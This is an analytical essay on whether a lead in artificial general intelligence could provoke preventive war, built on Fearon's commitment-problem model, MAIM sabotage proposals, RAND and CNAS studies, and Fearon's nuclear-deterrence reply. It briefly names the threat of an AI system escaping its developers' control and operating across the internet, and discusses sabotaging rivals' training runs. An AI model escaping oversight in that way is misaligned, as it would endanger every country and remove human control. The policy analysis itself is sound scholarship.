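# Would a lead in artificial general intelligence cause a preventive war? International relations scholars on the commitment problem

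## Why a state may attack before its rival grows stronger

A preventive attack is a state's use of force to stop or slow a rival's expected gain in power. It can be sabotage or a cyberattack as well as open war. Since 2018, scholars and analysts of international relations have asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, would give states a reason to launch such an attack. They mostly have the United States and China in mind. If one had AGI or was about to have it, the other might expect to be much weaker soon and prefer to attack while it still could.

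This debate builds on a theory from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon argued that a state that is losing power may attack because its rising rival cannot bind itself to show restraint later. Scholars disagree about whether AGI fits the theory. Some think an AGI lead would give rivals good reason to strike. Others, including Fearon in 2025, think the shift in military power would probably be too small, or the losses from attacking too great, to justify an attack. A third group studies how the leading state could make a promise of restraint believable.

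### The bargaining range

Fearon asked why states fight when both sides know beforehand that war is expensive. Whatever settlement ends a war, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it at the start and keeping what the fighting destroyed. The absence of a world government doesn't explain why they fail to reach that agreement, and neither does each side's expectation that it will gain more from war than it loses.

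In his example, two bargainers have to split $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so any split that gives the first bargainer between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting. The set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting is called the bargaining range. In general, if state A would win with probability p, and war costs the two sides a and b as shares of the prize, the range for A's share runs from p − a to p + b. Its width is the total cost of the war, so more destructive wars leave more room for a deal.

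The result needs a few assumptions, and the one that looks weakest is that the parties can divide the prize. A throne, for example, can go to only one prince. Fearon thought side payments could usually solve this problem. Robert Powell (2006) went further in *War as a Commitment Problem*. He argued that war over an indivisible prize is a destructive lottery, and that both sides would prefer to draw lots at the same odds without fighting, but they have no way to make the loser accept the result.

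Fearon gave two main explanations for why rational leaders still fight. One is private information. If each side feels sure of winning, war looks worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. Sharing what they know would resolve the disagreement, but each side gains by bluffing about its strength or hiding it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders expected an almost certain victory over Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even. Japan could not correct the Russians, because they would not have believed an unsupported announcement, and a convincing explanation would have revealed Japan's war plan.

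Private information is a weaker explanation for long wars. Powell pointed out that after a few years of fighting, each side usually knows what the other can do, yet many wars go on. He also thought it was an odd way to explain the war in 1939, since British leaders became more willing to fight as they learned more about what Hitler wanted. Cases like these need an explanation that works even when both sides know everything.

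### Three commitment problems

Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself to keep it. He described three situations that cause this problem.

The simplest commitment problem comes from a large first-strike advantage. Two gunslingers would both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to stop them. In the $100 example, if whoever attacks first wins three times in four, a surprise attack is worth 75 − 20 = $55 after the cost of fighting. Each side then needs at least $55 to leave the other alone, but there is only $100 to share. An attack in this situation is preemptive, meaning that a state uses force because it believes its rival is about to attack. Fearon doubted that this mechanism often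 causes wars by itself, since the powers of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and so make other disputes more dangerous.

A commitment problem can also arise when the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns might have given them up to avoid a war, but they refused, in large part because they expected Stalin to use the stronger position the islands gave him to demand more. The Winter War followed.

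Another case is shifting power, in which one state expects to grow stronger whatever the two agree. Preventive attacks arise in this case, and the argument about AGI concerns it too. Fearon judged preventive motives more common than preemptive ones, and quoted the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders watched Russia's army grow and feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia had every reason to promise moderation there, to avoid being attacked while it was still weak. But everyone could see that once Russia was strong, Austria would have to put up with a more assertive Russian policy. Fearon thought the preventive motive made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but that other causes also contributed.

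### How large a shift is large enough

Fearon's model of shifting power gives an exact condition for such an attack. Two states divide a good worth 1 in each period. They discount the future, so a unit next period is worth d today, where d is below 1. Keeping the whole good forever is worth 1/(1 − d), or 10 when d is 0.9. In each period the rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or fights. The winner of a war keeps the whole good from then on. The rising state would win with probability p1 in the first period and with a higher probability, p2, in every later one. War reduces the declining state's total payoff by a fixed amount, c.

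If the declining state fights at once, it can expect

(1 − p1)/(1 − d) − c.

If it waits, the rising state will demand as much as it can from the second period on without provoking a war. That is a share of p2 + c(1 − d), and it leaves the declining state with exactly what a war would be worth to it by then, (1 − p2)/(1 − d) − c. The rising state can sweeten this only in the first period, by handing over the entire good. So the best peace on offer is worth

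1 + d[(1 − p2)/(1 − d) − c].

War beats this peace when the first expression is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and collecting terms gives Fearon's condition:

d·p2 − p1 > c(1 − d)².

War would hurt the rising state too, so it would promise its rival more than one period's worth of the disputed good. But once it is strong, it has no reason to keep that promise. This problem can arise even when neither state is mistaken about anything or especially greedy.

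The table shows some cases with d = 0.9 and p1 = 0.3. The last two rows add a threat to the declining state's existence, which Fearon's model does not include.

| Case | Value of war now | Value of the best peace | Declining state |
|---|---|---|---|
| p2 = 0.6, c = 2 | 7 − 2 = 5 | 1 + 0.9 × (4 − 2) = 2.8 | attacks |
| p2 = 0.35, c = 2 | 7 − 2 = 5 | 1 + 0.9 × (6.5 − 2) = 5.05 | holds back |
| any rise, c = 7 | 7 − 7 = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | holds back |
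| c = 7, elimination costs 20 | 0 − 0.3 × 20 = −6 | 1 − 0.9 × 20 = −17 | attacks |
| c = 30, elimination costs 20 | −23 − 0.3 × 20 = −29 | 1 − 0.9 × 20 = −17 | holds back |

When war costs 2, the tipping point is a p2 of about 0.356. Even a rise of less than six percentage points is enough to bring on an attack, because the declining state would bear the cost of war only once but the loss of power permanently.

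The formula does not hold at a cost of 7. It assumes that the rising state can later demand p2 + c(1 − d), which here is more than the whole good. Since the rising state cannot take more than everything, the declining state can always count on the 1 it receives in the first period, while a war is worth 0 to it. It therefore has no reason to attack, although the formula would predict an attack for every p2 above about 0.41. With these numbers, any cost above 6 rules out an attack, however large the shift in power.

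In Fearon's model the declining state fears the poor peace it will have to accept later, rather than a later invasion. In his example, the war over Kuwait, nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but an Iraq that dominated the oil market would have had a great deal of leverage over it. In the fourth row, a state that loses the war or lets its rival rise instead ceases to exist, which it counts as a loss of 20. War at a cost of 7 is still terrible, but waiting is worse, and the declining state attacks whenever war would cost it less than 18.

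That result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival's rise makes the state's elimination certain. If the probability of elimination were only q, peace would be worth 1 − 18q, and at a cost c of 7 the state would attack only if q were above about 0.39. Much of the disagreement about AGI is in effect about q and c.

Fearon also described ways to avoid a preventive war. A rising state can sometimes give away or limit the sources of its new strength. He saw an example in the old European custom of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. The declining state could also avoid war by committing itself to fight later rather than yield, if it were able to, because its bargaining position would then never weaken.

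The model also assumes that a war settles the matter permanently. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected that the standard account never specifies how fighting solves the commitment problem. The objection matters most for a limited strike. If an attack sets a rival back by only a few years, the attacker will face the same choice again after that, so the attack is worth less than the table suggests.

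### Why speed matters

In the first row of the table, the declining state attacks because the rising state's chance of victory increases by 0.3 all at once. If that chance instead climbs from 0.3 to 0.6 in six steps of 0.05, the declining state never attacks. It loses so little at each step that the rising state can make up the loss out of that period's good, without a long-term promise.

Powell built a general theory around large, rapid shifts of this sort. He argues that peace fails when the shift in power over one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the good after each side has received what it could get by fighting. In his model of preventive war the declining state makes the offers, so the result does not depend on Fearon's assumption that the rising state dictates terms. If war destroys a fraction k of the good, and the states care nearly as much about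 the future as the present, a one-step rise of D in the rival's chance of winning leads to war when D(1 − k) > k. For example, if war would destroy a fifth of the good, the rival's chance of winning must rise by more than 0.25 in one step to cause a war.

He then showed that Fearon's other two commitment problems also involve sudden shifts in power. A state that declines to use a first-strike advantage gives its rival the chance to use one, and this suddenly shifts power to the rival. On territory, later work by Fearon had found that a long series of small concessions need not end in war if each one changes the military balance only slightly. The risk of war arises when a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, changes the balance sharply.

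Powell identified one motive for attack that does not require a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may decide that one war would be cheaper than deterring its rival forever. In 1953, President Eisenhower seems to have believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of doing so indefinitely might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship.

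### Visible and hidden build-ups

So far, the shift in power has been taken as given. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argued that most large and rapid shifts happen because a government decides to invest in weapons, and this changes the prediction. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, a government that starts a weapons programme knows it will be attacked before the weapons are ready. It would pay for the programme, suffer a war and gain nothing from either, so the threat of preventive war deters it from starting the programme, and no war occurs.

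A government that might be able to build a new weapon in secret may be tempted to finish it before its rival can respond. The rival knows this, and may attack on suspicion, without conclusive evidence that a programme exists. Debs and Monteiro made this argument with the 2003 Iraq War in mind. The political scientist David Lake, replying to them on the blog Duck of Minerva, called the time lag in their model its key innovation. In the model, investment changes the odds of victory only after a delay, and a preventive war makes sense during that delay.

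The peaceful outcome in this result requires a believable threat as well as good intelligence. The threat is believable only if the state making it would find a preventive war worth fighting. If war costs 7, as in the third row of the table, the rising state can build openly and nobody will stop it.

### Rising challenger or declining leader

Power-transition theory, an older line of research, attributes major wars to the rising state instead. A. F. K. Organski, who set out the theory in 1958, argued that these wars come when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state and fights to remake an international order that no longer reflects the challenger's strength. Dale Copeland replied in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the typical initiator is a dominant military power that believes it is declining and expects the decline to be deep.

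Fearon's logic supports Copeland on timing. A rising challenger should wait, because next year it will get better terms and have better odds in any war. Parity has no special importance in Fearon's condition for war either. If the rival's chance of victory is about to rise from 0.05 to 0.3, and war has a cost of 2, the declining state attacks even though the rival is not close to being its equal. Organski's challenger makes more sense as a case of private information, where the leader refuses concessions because it does not realise how strong the challenger has become.

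An AGI lead could produce a case that neither of them had mainly in mind. If the United States got there first, the strongest state would be rising and China, already weaker, would be declining. If the rising state would win seven times in ten even before the shift, war at a cost of 2 is worth 1 to the declining state. That is no more than the worst peace it could face, so it gains nothing by attacking, whatever the size of the shift. But if its survival is at stake and elimination costs 20, as in the fourth row, war is worth −13 and peace −17, so it does better to attack.

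## The argument that an AGI lead would give states reason to strike

The argument for expecting a preventive attack begins with the claim that AGI could quickly and greatly increase the power of the state that has it, and that rivals might never be able to undo the increase. Rivals would probably notice in advance, because advanced AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide. The leading state could promise not to exploit its new strength, but nothing would hold it to that promise later. A rival that believes all of this may prefer to attack early.

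Writers who set out these steps don't necessarily conclude that war is likely. Some hope that the threat of attack would slow the race, and others cite the danger as a reason to prepare for it or to avoid racing at all.

### Dafoe's research agenda

The political scientist Allan Dafoe made an early version of this argument in *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda he wrote at the University of Oxford. He listed great-power war among four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. He thought AI might create extreme first-strike advantages, shifts in power or new means of destruction, each of which could "tempt a great power to initiate a preventive war".

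Dafoe was mostly posing questions for other researchers, and he did not predict a war. He asked whether a leader could stay ahead by closing off its research, how sure it could be of its rivals' progress, and which states might form alliances to protect a lead. He also conjectured that states are more likely to reach agreements if each side can quickly check that the other is complying, and if a state that cheats would need a long time to gain much from it. Both conditions affect whether a rival could rely on a promise of restraint. He thought AI looked less promising than other fields on both, though he hoped that technical work could improve matters.

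He also asked whether a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is small. A developer with a competitor close behind may neglect safety. But the risk of preventive attack seems to grow with the lead, since a rival that is further behind may expect to lose more power. Keeping research secret to widen the lead could therefore reduce the risk of accidents but increase the risk of attack.

### What could shift power so far and so fast

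Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND gave a more concrete account of how AGI could change the balance of power. He and his colleague Joel Predd published a list of five problems in February 2025, and Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented it to a US Senate subcommittee the next month:

- A "wonder weapon" might suddenly appear and give one state a significant first-mover advantage, meaning a gain that later arrivals cannot easily undo.
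- The balance of power might change more broadly as armed forces adopt AGI.
- AGI might teach non-experts to make dangerous weapons.
- AGI might become an actor in its own right, for example by escaping its developers' control and operating across the internet.
- The race to build AGI might itself cause a period of instability.

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is an AI system so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyber defences that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike". In Fearon's model this would be a large, one-step increase in the rising state's chance of victory, the kind of shift most likely to bring on a preventive attack. The weapon would also create a first-strike advantage. If two states had one, each would have a reason to use it first. Rivals could therefore have a preventive motive while one state was building the weapon and a preemptive motive afterwards.

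The broader shift fits the theory less well than the wonder weapon does, so the case for a strike depends more on the weapon. Mitre suggests that AGI could change the contests between hiding and finding forces, precision and mass, and centralised and decentralised command. Armed forces would have to adopt AGI at scale for this to happen, which would probably take years, and such a gradual shift gives a rival much less reason to attack. It is also hard to predict which state these changes would favour.

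Instability is different because it is the outcome that Fearon's theory tries to explain. Mitre worries that pursuing superiority could trigger a conflict instead of deterring one. That could happen before anyone has AGI, since states act on what they expect. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a Perry World House collection commissioned with RAND, discusses whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. By Fearon's logic, a preventive attack would come before AGI, because the declining state has less to gain from fighting once its rival is strong.

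The two remaining problems do not fit a two-state model. But an AI system that escaped control would matter to a rival's decision, because it could harm the rival even if the leading state kept every promise. This is not a commitment problem by itself. The leading state would suffer too, so if both governments believed in the danger, both would want to slow down.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out the usual argument for why the shift in power would last in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. The paper is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. Once AI systems can do AI research, each improvement could speed up the next, and a small lead could grow into a very large one. The leader could then interfere with its rivals' AI projects and build an economic and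 eventually a military advantage. The end point is a decisive strategic advantage, in which one state can secure its preferred outcomes against all others and keep that ability indefinitely. On this view, states would have reason to attack an AGI leader mainly because its lead could turn into an ASI lead.

### Why a rival might see it coming and not trust the leader

Delaney assumes the United States leads and China might attack, though he thinks the same reasoning would apply with the roles reversed. He expects China to watch American AI closely, and doubts that American developers have good enough security to stop it. China would also need time to react, which it would probably have if AI progress accelerated over months or years. If the change were faster, China might notice too late, and if it were slower, the United States might never gain a decisive advantage. The argument therefore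 depends on the shift happening at an intermediate speed, whereas in Fearon's model a faster shift only makes an attack more likely, because both sides already know it is coming.

Observing a rival's technology is also easier than predicting its effects. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they kept that view and turned out to be wrong, China could know a great deal about American projects and still see no reason to attack them.

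If China did see the danger, it would have to decide how far to trust the United States. Delaney points out that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments it thought were challenging its core interests. He finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it after it gained a decisive advantage, because the usual forms of international pressure would no longer work. One option he considers is to build a ban on overthrowing foreign governments into American AI systems, but he suspects the United States would be reluctant to constrain itself.

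This is Fearon's commitment problem in an extreme form. In his model, the rising state must still leave its rival something after the shift, because the rival can threaten a costly war. A state with a decisive advantage might not have to. In the earlier example, the rising state starts with a 0.3 chance of victory. If that chance rises to 1, the declining state can count only on a payoff of 1 from the first period, while war is worth 7 minus its cost. It therefore attacks if war costs less than 6, even if nobody threatens its existence.

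Delaney does give one reason for China to be less afraid. A state able to overthrow any rival may still find that the losses would outweigh the gains. A confrontation could divert resources from very rapid economic growth and end profitable trade, and if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived, American cities would be at risk. In the earlier model, this lowers the probability that the rival's rise leads to the declining state's elimination.

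Some opponents of racing conclude that a state could race to superintelligence without a significant risk of great-power war in only three situations. Its rivals might not realise how important the technology is, but then the state would be relying on their ignorance of something it considers decisive. It might develop the technology in secret, but the scale of the data centres makes that very difficult. Or its rivals might believe that they could win the race themselves, but then the race would have to be too close for the state to be sure of victory, and supporters of racing usually want a comfortable lead.

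### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version of the argument treats the threat of attack as a source of stability. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers deter each other because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly degrade a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, or bomb the data centre running it.

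Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals would have reason to do this whether or not the project went well. If the leading state lost control of its AI, every country would be in danger. If it kept control, it could directly threaten the survival of the others. They also think AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, and that MAIM therefore already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

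If MAIM works as intended, nobody has to attack. A government that expects sabotage has little to gain from racing ahead, just as a government in Debs and Monteiro's model has little to gain from a visible weapons programme. In both cases, rivals must be able to see the project and be willing to act. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favour MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. They should also want developers to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that foreign governments can see what they are doing.

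Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds artificial superintelligence. If China expects this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it will take action that delays American AI development by at least six months. If it does, he thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that all of this happens.

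The first two claims matter most for whether an AGI lead would cause a preventive attack, and their combined probability is 42%. That figure is high, but it covers much more than war. Delaney's possible actions range from cyberattacks and untraceable sabotage, such as paying criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, through the assassination of leading researchers and missile strikes, to nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the United States. He thinks China is far less likely to use the more violent methods. His odds are personal judgements, and he multiplies them as though the claims were largely independent, while acknowledging that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

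### Disputes over sabotage as a deterrent

For the arguments on each side, Delaney drew on critics from his own institute, RAND and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and on a response to those critics by Hendrycks and his co-author Khoja. He added some points of his own. Several objections concern nuclear deterrence and the danger of escalation, which would make any attack very risky. Others would apply even if an attack carried little risk.

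One objection is that MAIM has no clear red line. Unlike a nuclear strike, AI development is continuous, and even the point at which AI begins to improve itself is fuzzy. The United States could add computing power a little at a time, so that China never had an obvious moment to act. The effect of gradual shifts in Fearon's model gives this objection some support. Delaney replies that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet the possibility still restrains it. China could also begin with minor cyberattacks, which would show the United States where China's limits were and leave time to negotiate.

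China might also decide that it could catch up. If progress is fairly slow, or if China can keep stealing the files that contain trained American models, no large lead may develop. Theft is much less dangerous than an attack, and a state that can steal most of its rival's advantage has little reason to destroy it. Delaney points out, however, that a country with fewer AI chips could have the same models and still be unable to compete.

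The United States might respond to sabotage by moving its computing underground or spreading it over many sites. Delaney answers that computing is now concentrated and vulnerable, and that protecting it would take time and money, which would help China catch up. China might also hide malicious code in American models, or claim to have done so, and make the United States afraid to use them militarily. If attacks succeeded, he thinks China would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. Such a deal would need reliable verification, or each side would be tempted to break it first.

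Leaders might also find a strike unthinkable. Governments already carry out cyberattacks, but a missile strike on another country's civilian AI project is far outside accepted behaviour. Such norms can change, and some recent evidence suggests that data centres are losing their protection. In March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) called it the first deliberate attack on private-sector data centres. But Iran was retaliating in a war that had already started, so this is weak evidence about whether a state would start a war to stop an AI project.

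### The argument in Washington

American officials had accepted several of the argument's premises before they began to discuss attacks. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, policy circles adopted the ideas that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. The main result was an attempt to slow China by restricting its access to chips. Michael Kuiken, a member of a congressional commission on China, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover" on AGI.

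RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a policy exercise in which China starts a crash programme to develop AGI and an American company then claims to have reached it. Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Participants also had to judge whether technical claims about AI were true, and in a real crisis a government that misjudged such claims might attack because of the error. Leaders facing a nuclear-armed rival may, however, be more careful than advisers in an exercise.

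*Superpowers and AGI*, a study published in August 2026 by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), brought preventive attack into public debate. In it Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. He considers four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. He recommends that policymakers run an exercise on the circumstances in which the United States might act to prevent a Chinese AGI and the means it might use. His summary does not mention strikes on data centres.

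Press coverage concentrated on the strikes. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that a lagging state could sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes also discusses bombing the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, possibly before China has finished building it. But he calls bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. He wants the government to study whether such measures are feasible, but does not recommend carrying them out now.

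The Chinese news site Guancha condemned the proposal in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), whose title describes it as "extremely reckless". Guancha acknowledged that a think-tank report is not American policy, but argued that discussing such strikes openly would poison relations anyway. Planning a preventive attack in public may deter a rival, but it may also convince the rival that it has to protect its data centres and speed up its AI work.

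Stokes does not think AGI would automatically make either country dominant. A state would have to turn it into wealth, military strength or influence, and he thinks states might sometimes fail to do so. He also describes AGI as a rising priority for China, but not the central goal it is in Silicon Valley. His scenario of an American attack reverses Delaney's. The United States is the strong state that fears decline, as in Copeland's theory of major war. Stokes considers such an attack possible because China might make a surprise breakthrough, perhaps through its work on robotics.

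The United States is currently months ahead of China. As Guancha describes it, Stokes's report puts the US lead in advanced models at several months, based on an assessment by the research group Epoch AI. In testimony to a House committee, Mahmood (2026) cited an earlier Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023.

The military value of a seven-month lead in AI models depends on how AI progresses. If progress is gradual, China could match the American models before the United States had made much use of them, but the lead could matter enormously if AI research becomes automated. A short lead also makes limited sabotage more attractive. Leventoğlu and Slantchev's work suggests that an attack is worth less if it only postpones the problem. But a six-month delay, Delaney's threshold for a successful attack, would be nearly enough for China to close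 a seven-month gap, provided that its own projects kept going.

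## The reply that the shift would be too small or a strike too costly

Fearon himself doubts that AGI would give states good reason to attack. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), a chapter in the Perry World House collection, he argued that nuclear weapons would still protect the states that have them, even from a rival with AGI. Their protection comes from a secure second strike, the ability of their nuclear forces to survive a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. If AGI leaves that ability intact, a state that falls behind has much less to fear.

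Fearon uses "AGI" broadly, for everything from today's models to superintelligence, but he insists that its power has some limits. If AGI could have any power that physics allows, no defence would be possible, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

### Two ways to undo nuclear deterrence

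AGI could end this protection by making a disarming first strike possible. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Fearon points out that thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse under real conditions, so even an AGI could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender can also make the task harder by adding decoys or making random choices that an AGI could not predict.

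Cyberattacks on command systems might replace some of the missiles, but their effect would probably be temporary. States can also protect these systems by disconnecting them from outside networks. Fearon admits he has no answer if AGI could brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge, but he adds that nuclear weapons might not be among a country's five worst problems then.

The other possibility is a near-perfect defence, which he finds even less likely. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm the defender's sensors. A state could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles, by smuggling small bombs into its rival's cities as traffickers smuggle drugs, or by sending them into ports on underwater drones. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

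### Wrestling matches and auctions

Fearon compares intense conflicts between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, decided by size, strength and skill. He says conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the dispute matters at least as much as the balance of conventional forces.

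Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half the population of South Korea and 7% of the population of the United States. It would need a great-power ally to survive an attack by a determined major power if it had no nuclear weapons, but its arsenal makes it fairly safe from invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads and still has not managed to coerce North Korea into giving up its own. Fearon infers that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not enable a country to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

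The example of North Korea is more convincing evidence that a nuclear state can survive than that it can keep its bargaining power. North Korea is safe from invasion but also poor and isolated, and a Chinese government might take considerable risks to avoid that position. In Fearon's 1995 model, the prospect of worse terms is enough to cause an attack. He answers that a nuclear state can also resist coercion over its vital interests. He accepts that AGI could help a state seize less important territory, and that better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

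He concludes that neither a wonder weapon nor a broad change in the balance of power, the first two of RAND's five problems, is likely enough to justify intensive arms racing or "preemptive attacks". An attack to stop a rival from getting AGI would be preventive, not preemptive, as his earlier article defines the terms, but his conclusion clearly covers it. He worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups to make biological weapons or spread distrust. He takes no position on AI systems that escape human control, so his argument does not address one of the motives for sabotage that supporters of MAIM describe.

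### How this changes the condition for war

Fearon's chapter has no equations, but his argument applies to two terms in the 1995 condition. The declining state's nuclear weapons keep p2 close to p1, because the rising state's new strength gains it little on the issues its rival cares about most. In the earlier example, a rise to 0.6 led to an attack but a rise to 0.35 did not. The rising state's own nuclear weapons increase c, the cost of attacking it.

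In this example, raising the cost of war from 2 to just under 6 moves the tipping point for p2 only from about 0.356 to 0.4. Above 6, as before, no shift is large enough to cause an attack. A moderate increase therefore does little to restrain a state that cares a lot about the future, but a catastrophic cost rules war out. The exception was a state that expected its rival's rise to eliminate it, and a secure second strike makes that fear much less reasonable.

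An attack on data centres might not lead to nuclear war, so its expected cost depends on how likely escalation is. Suppose a nuclear war would cost 100, ten times the value of keeping the whole disputed good forever. A 6% risk of nuclear war would then bring the expected cost to the limit of 6. A cyberattack with a 1% risk would have an expected cost of about 1, but it would also achieve far less than the victory Fearon assumes in his model.

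### Genius and speed on the battlefield

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by considering how armies fight. AGI would make better and faster decisions than human commanders, but he argues that neither advantage would be as decisive as it sounds.

Intelligence helps less against an opponent who is trying to be unpredictable. If a defender tosses a coin to decide which of two equally good routes to guard, even a perfect attacker will choose the guarded one half the time. Weisiger gives the example of Germany's conquest of France in 1940. Germany deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come, but if they had realised this sooner, they could have encircled the attacking army. An AGI might have found the best gamble available, but that gamble could still have failed. An AGI might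 also have blind spots, as today's AI systems do, and an enemy would look for them.

Speed could let swarms of drones overwhelm local defences. But in Ukraine both sides have responded to drones with jamming and even simple nets, and any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes an obvious target for the other. An army using AGI would have to keep replacing its losses, so its success would depend partly on its factories. Even a decisive victory might not bring political control. The United States had plenty of military power in Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not impose its preferred form of government.

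Weisiger therefore expects a fairly small first-mover advantage, and thinks armies could get many of the benefits of speed from AI well short of AGI. But his examples come from wars in which each side had some time to adapt, so they are less reassuring if the leader can improve its weapons much faster than its rival can respond.

### The technical case for a first strike

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an online essay by pimpale, assumes that by the mid-2030s AI can do most programming and routine office work, and that either the United States or China has a significant lead. It argues that the technologies for a first strike are already known but are too expensive or too slow to deploy in the numbers required, and that AI could change this by doing most of the research and engineering.

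The attack would come as a surprise in peacetime, when only a few of the target's submarines are at sea and most of its other weapons are in known places. Missiles fired from orbit or from submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. Satellites would help find the remaining submarines and any mobile launchers that had left their bases. The attacker would then have to shoot down any surviving missiles that the target launched. The United States has only 44 interceptors, each about 55% accurate, but the essay suggests that AI could make it affordable to put about 100,000 in space.

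This answers part of Fearon's argument, because the strike no longer has to destroy everything. But the defence must then be extremely reliable. If ten warheads survive and the defence has a 99% chance of stopping each one, there is still about a 10% chance that at least one gets through. With a hundred warheads, the chance is about 63%. The attacker also could not be sure the defence was that reliable, since nobody can test such a system against a real attack. And interceptors in space could not stop a bomb already hidden in a port.

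The essay does not assess whether any government would want to attempt this. It acknowledges that keeping the ability to retaliate is usually easier than building a defence, but replies mainly that better AI would let the attacker develop new methods faster than the defender could counter them. It estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years. A rival that noticed could use that time to send more submarines to sea, hide weapons elsewhere, or launch a preventive attack before p2 rose sharply. But the leader would still have its existing nuclear weapons, so the cost of attacking it would remain very high.

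Fearon's argument is stronger for now, because an attacker would have to defeat every way the defender could retaliate. His confidence is harder to justify if the attacker has a system far more intelligent than people. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) compare people speculating about whether such a system could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The warning is fair, but it gives a government no more reason to expect a first strike to succeed than to fail.

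### What leaders believe

A government that wrongly expects AGI to make its rival dominant has the same motive to attack as one that is right. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the Perry World House collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close it is or what it can really do. He notes that states have started disastrous wars out of strategic desperation, as Japan did in 1941, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive defeat in the race. Weisiger accepts that beliefs matter, and expects the military pursuit of AI to be destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about its immediate effects.

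Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell AGI when its rival feels insecure. The American government has limited control over how AGI is promoted, because AI companies are much louder than the government and have good reason to make large claims to investors.

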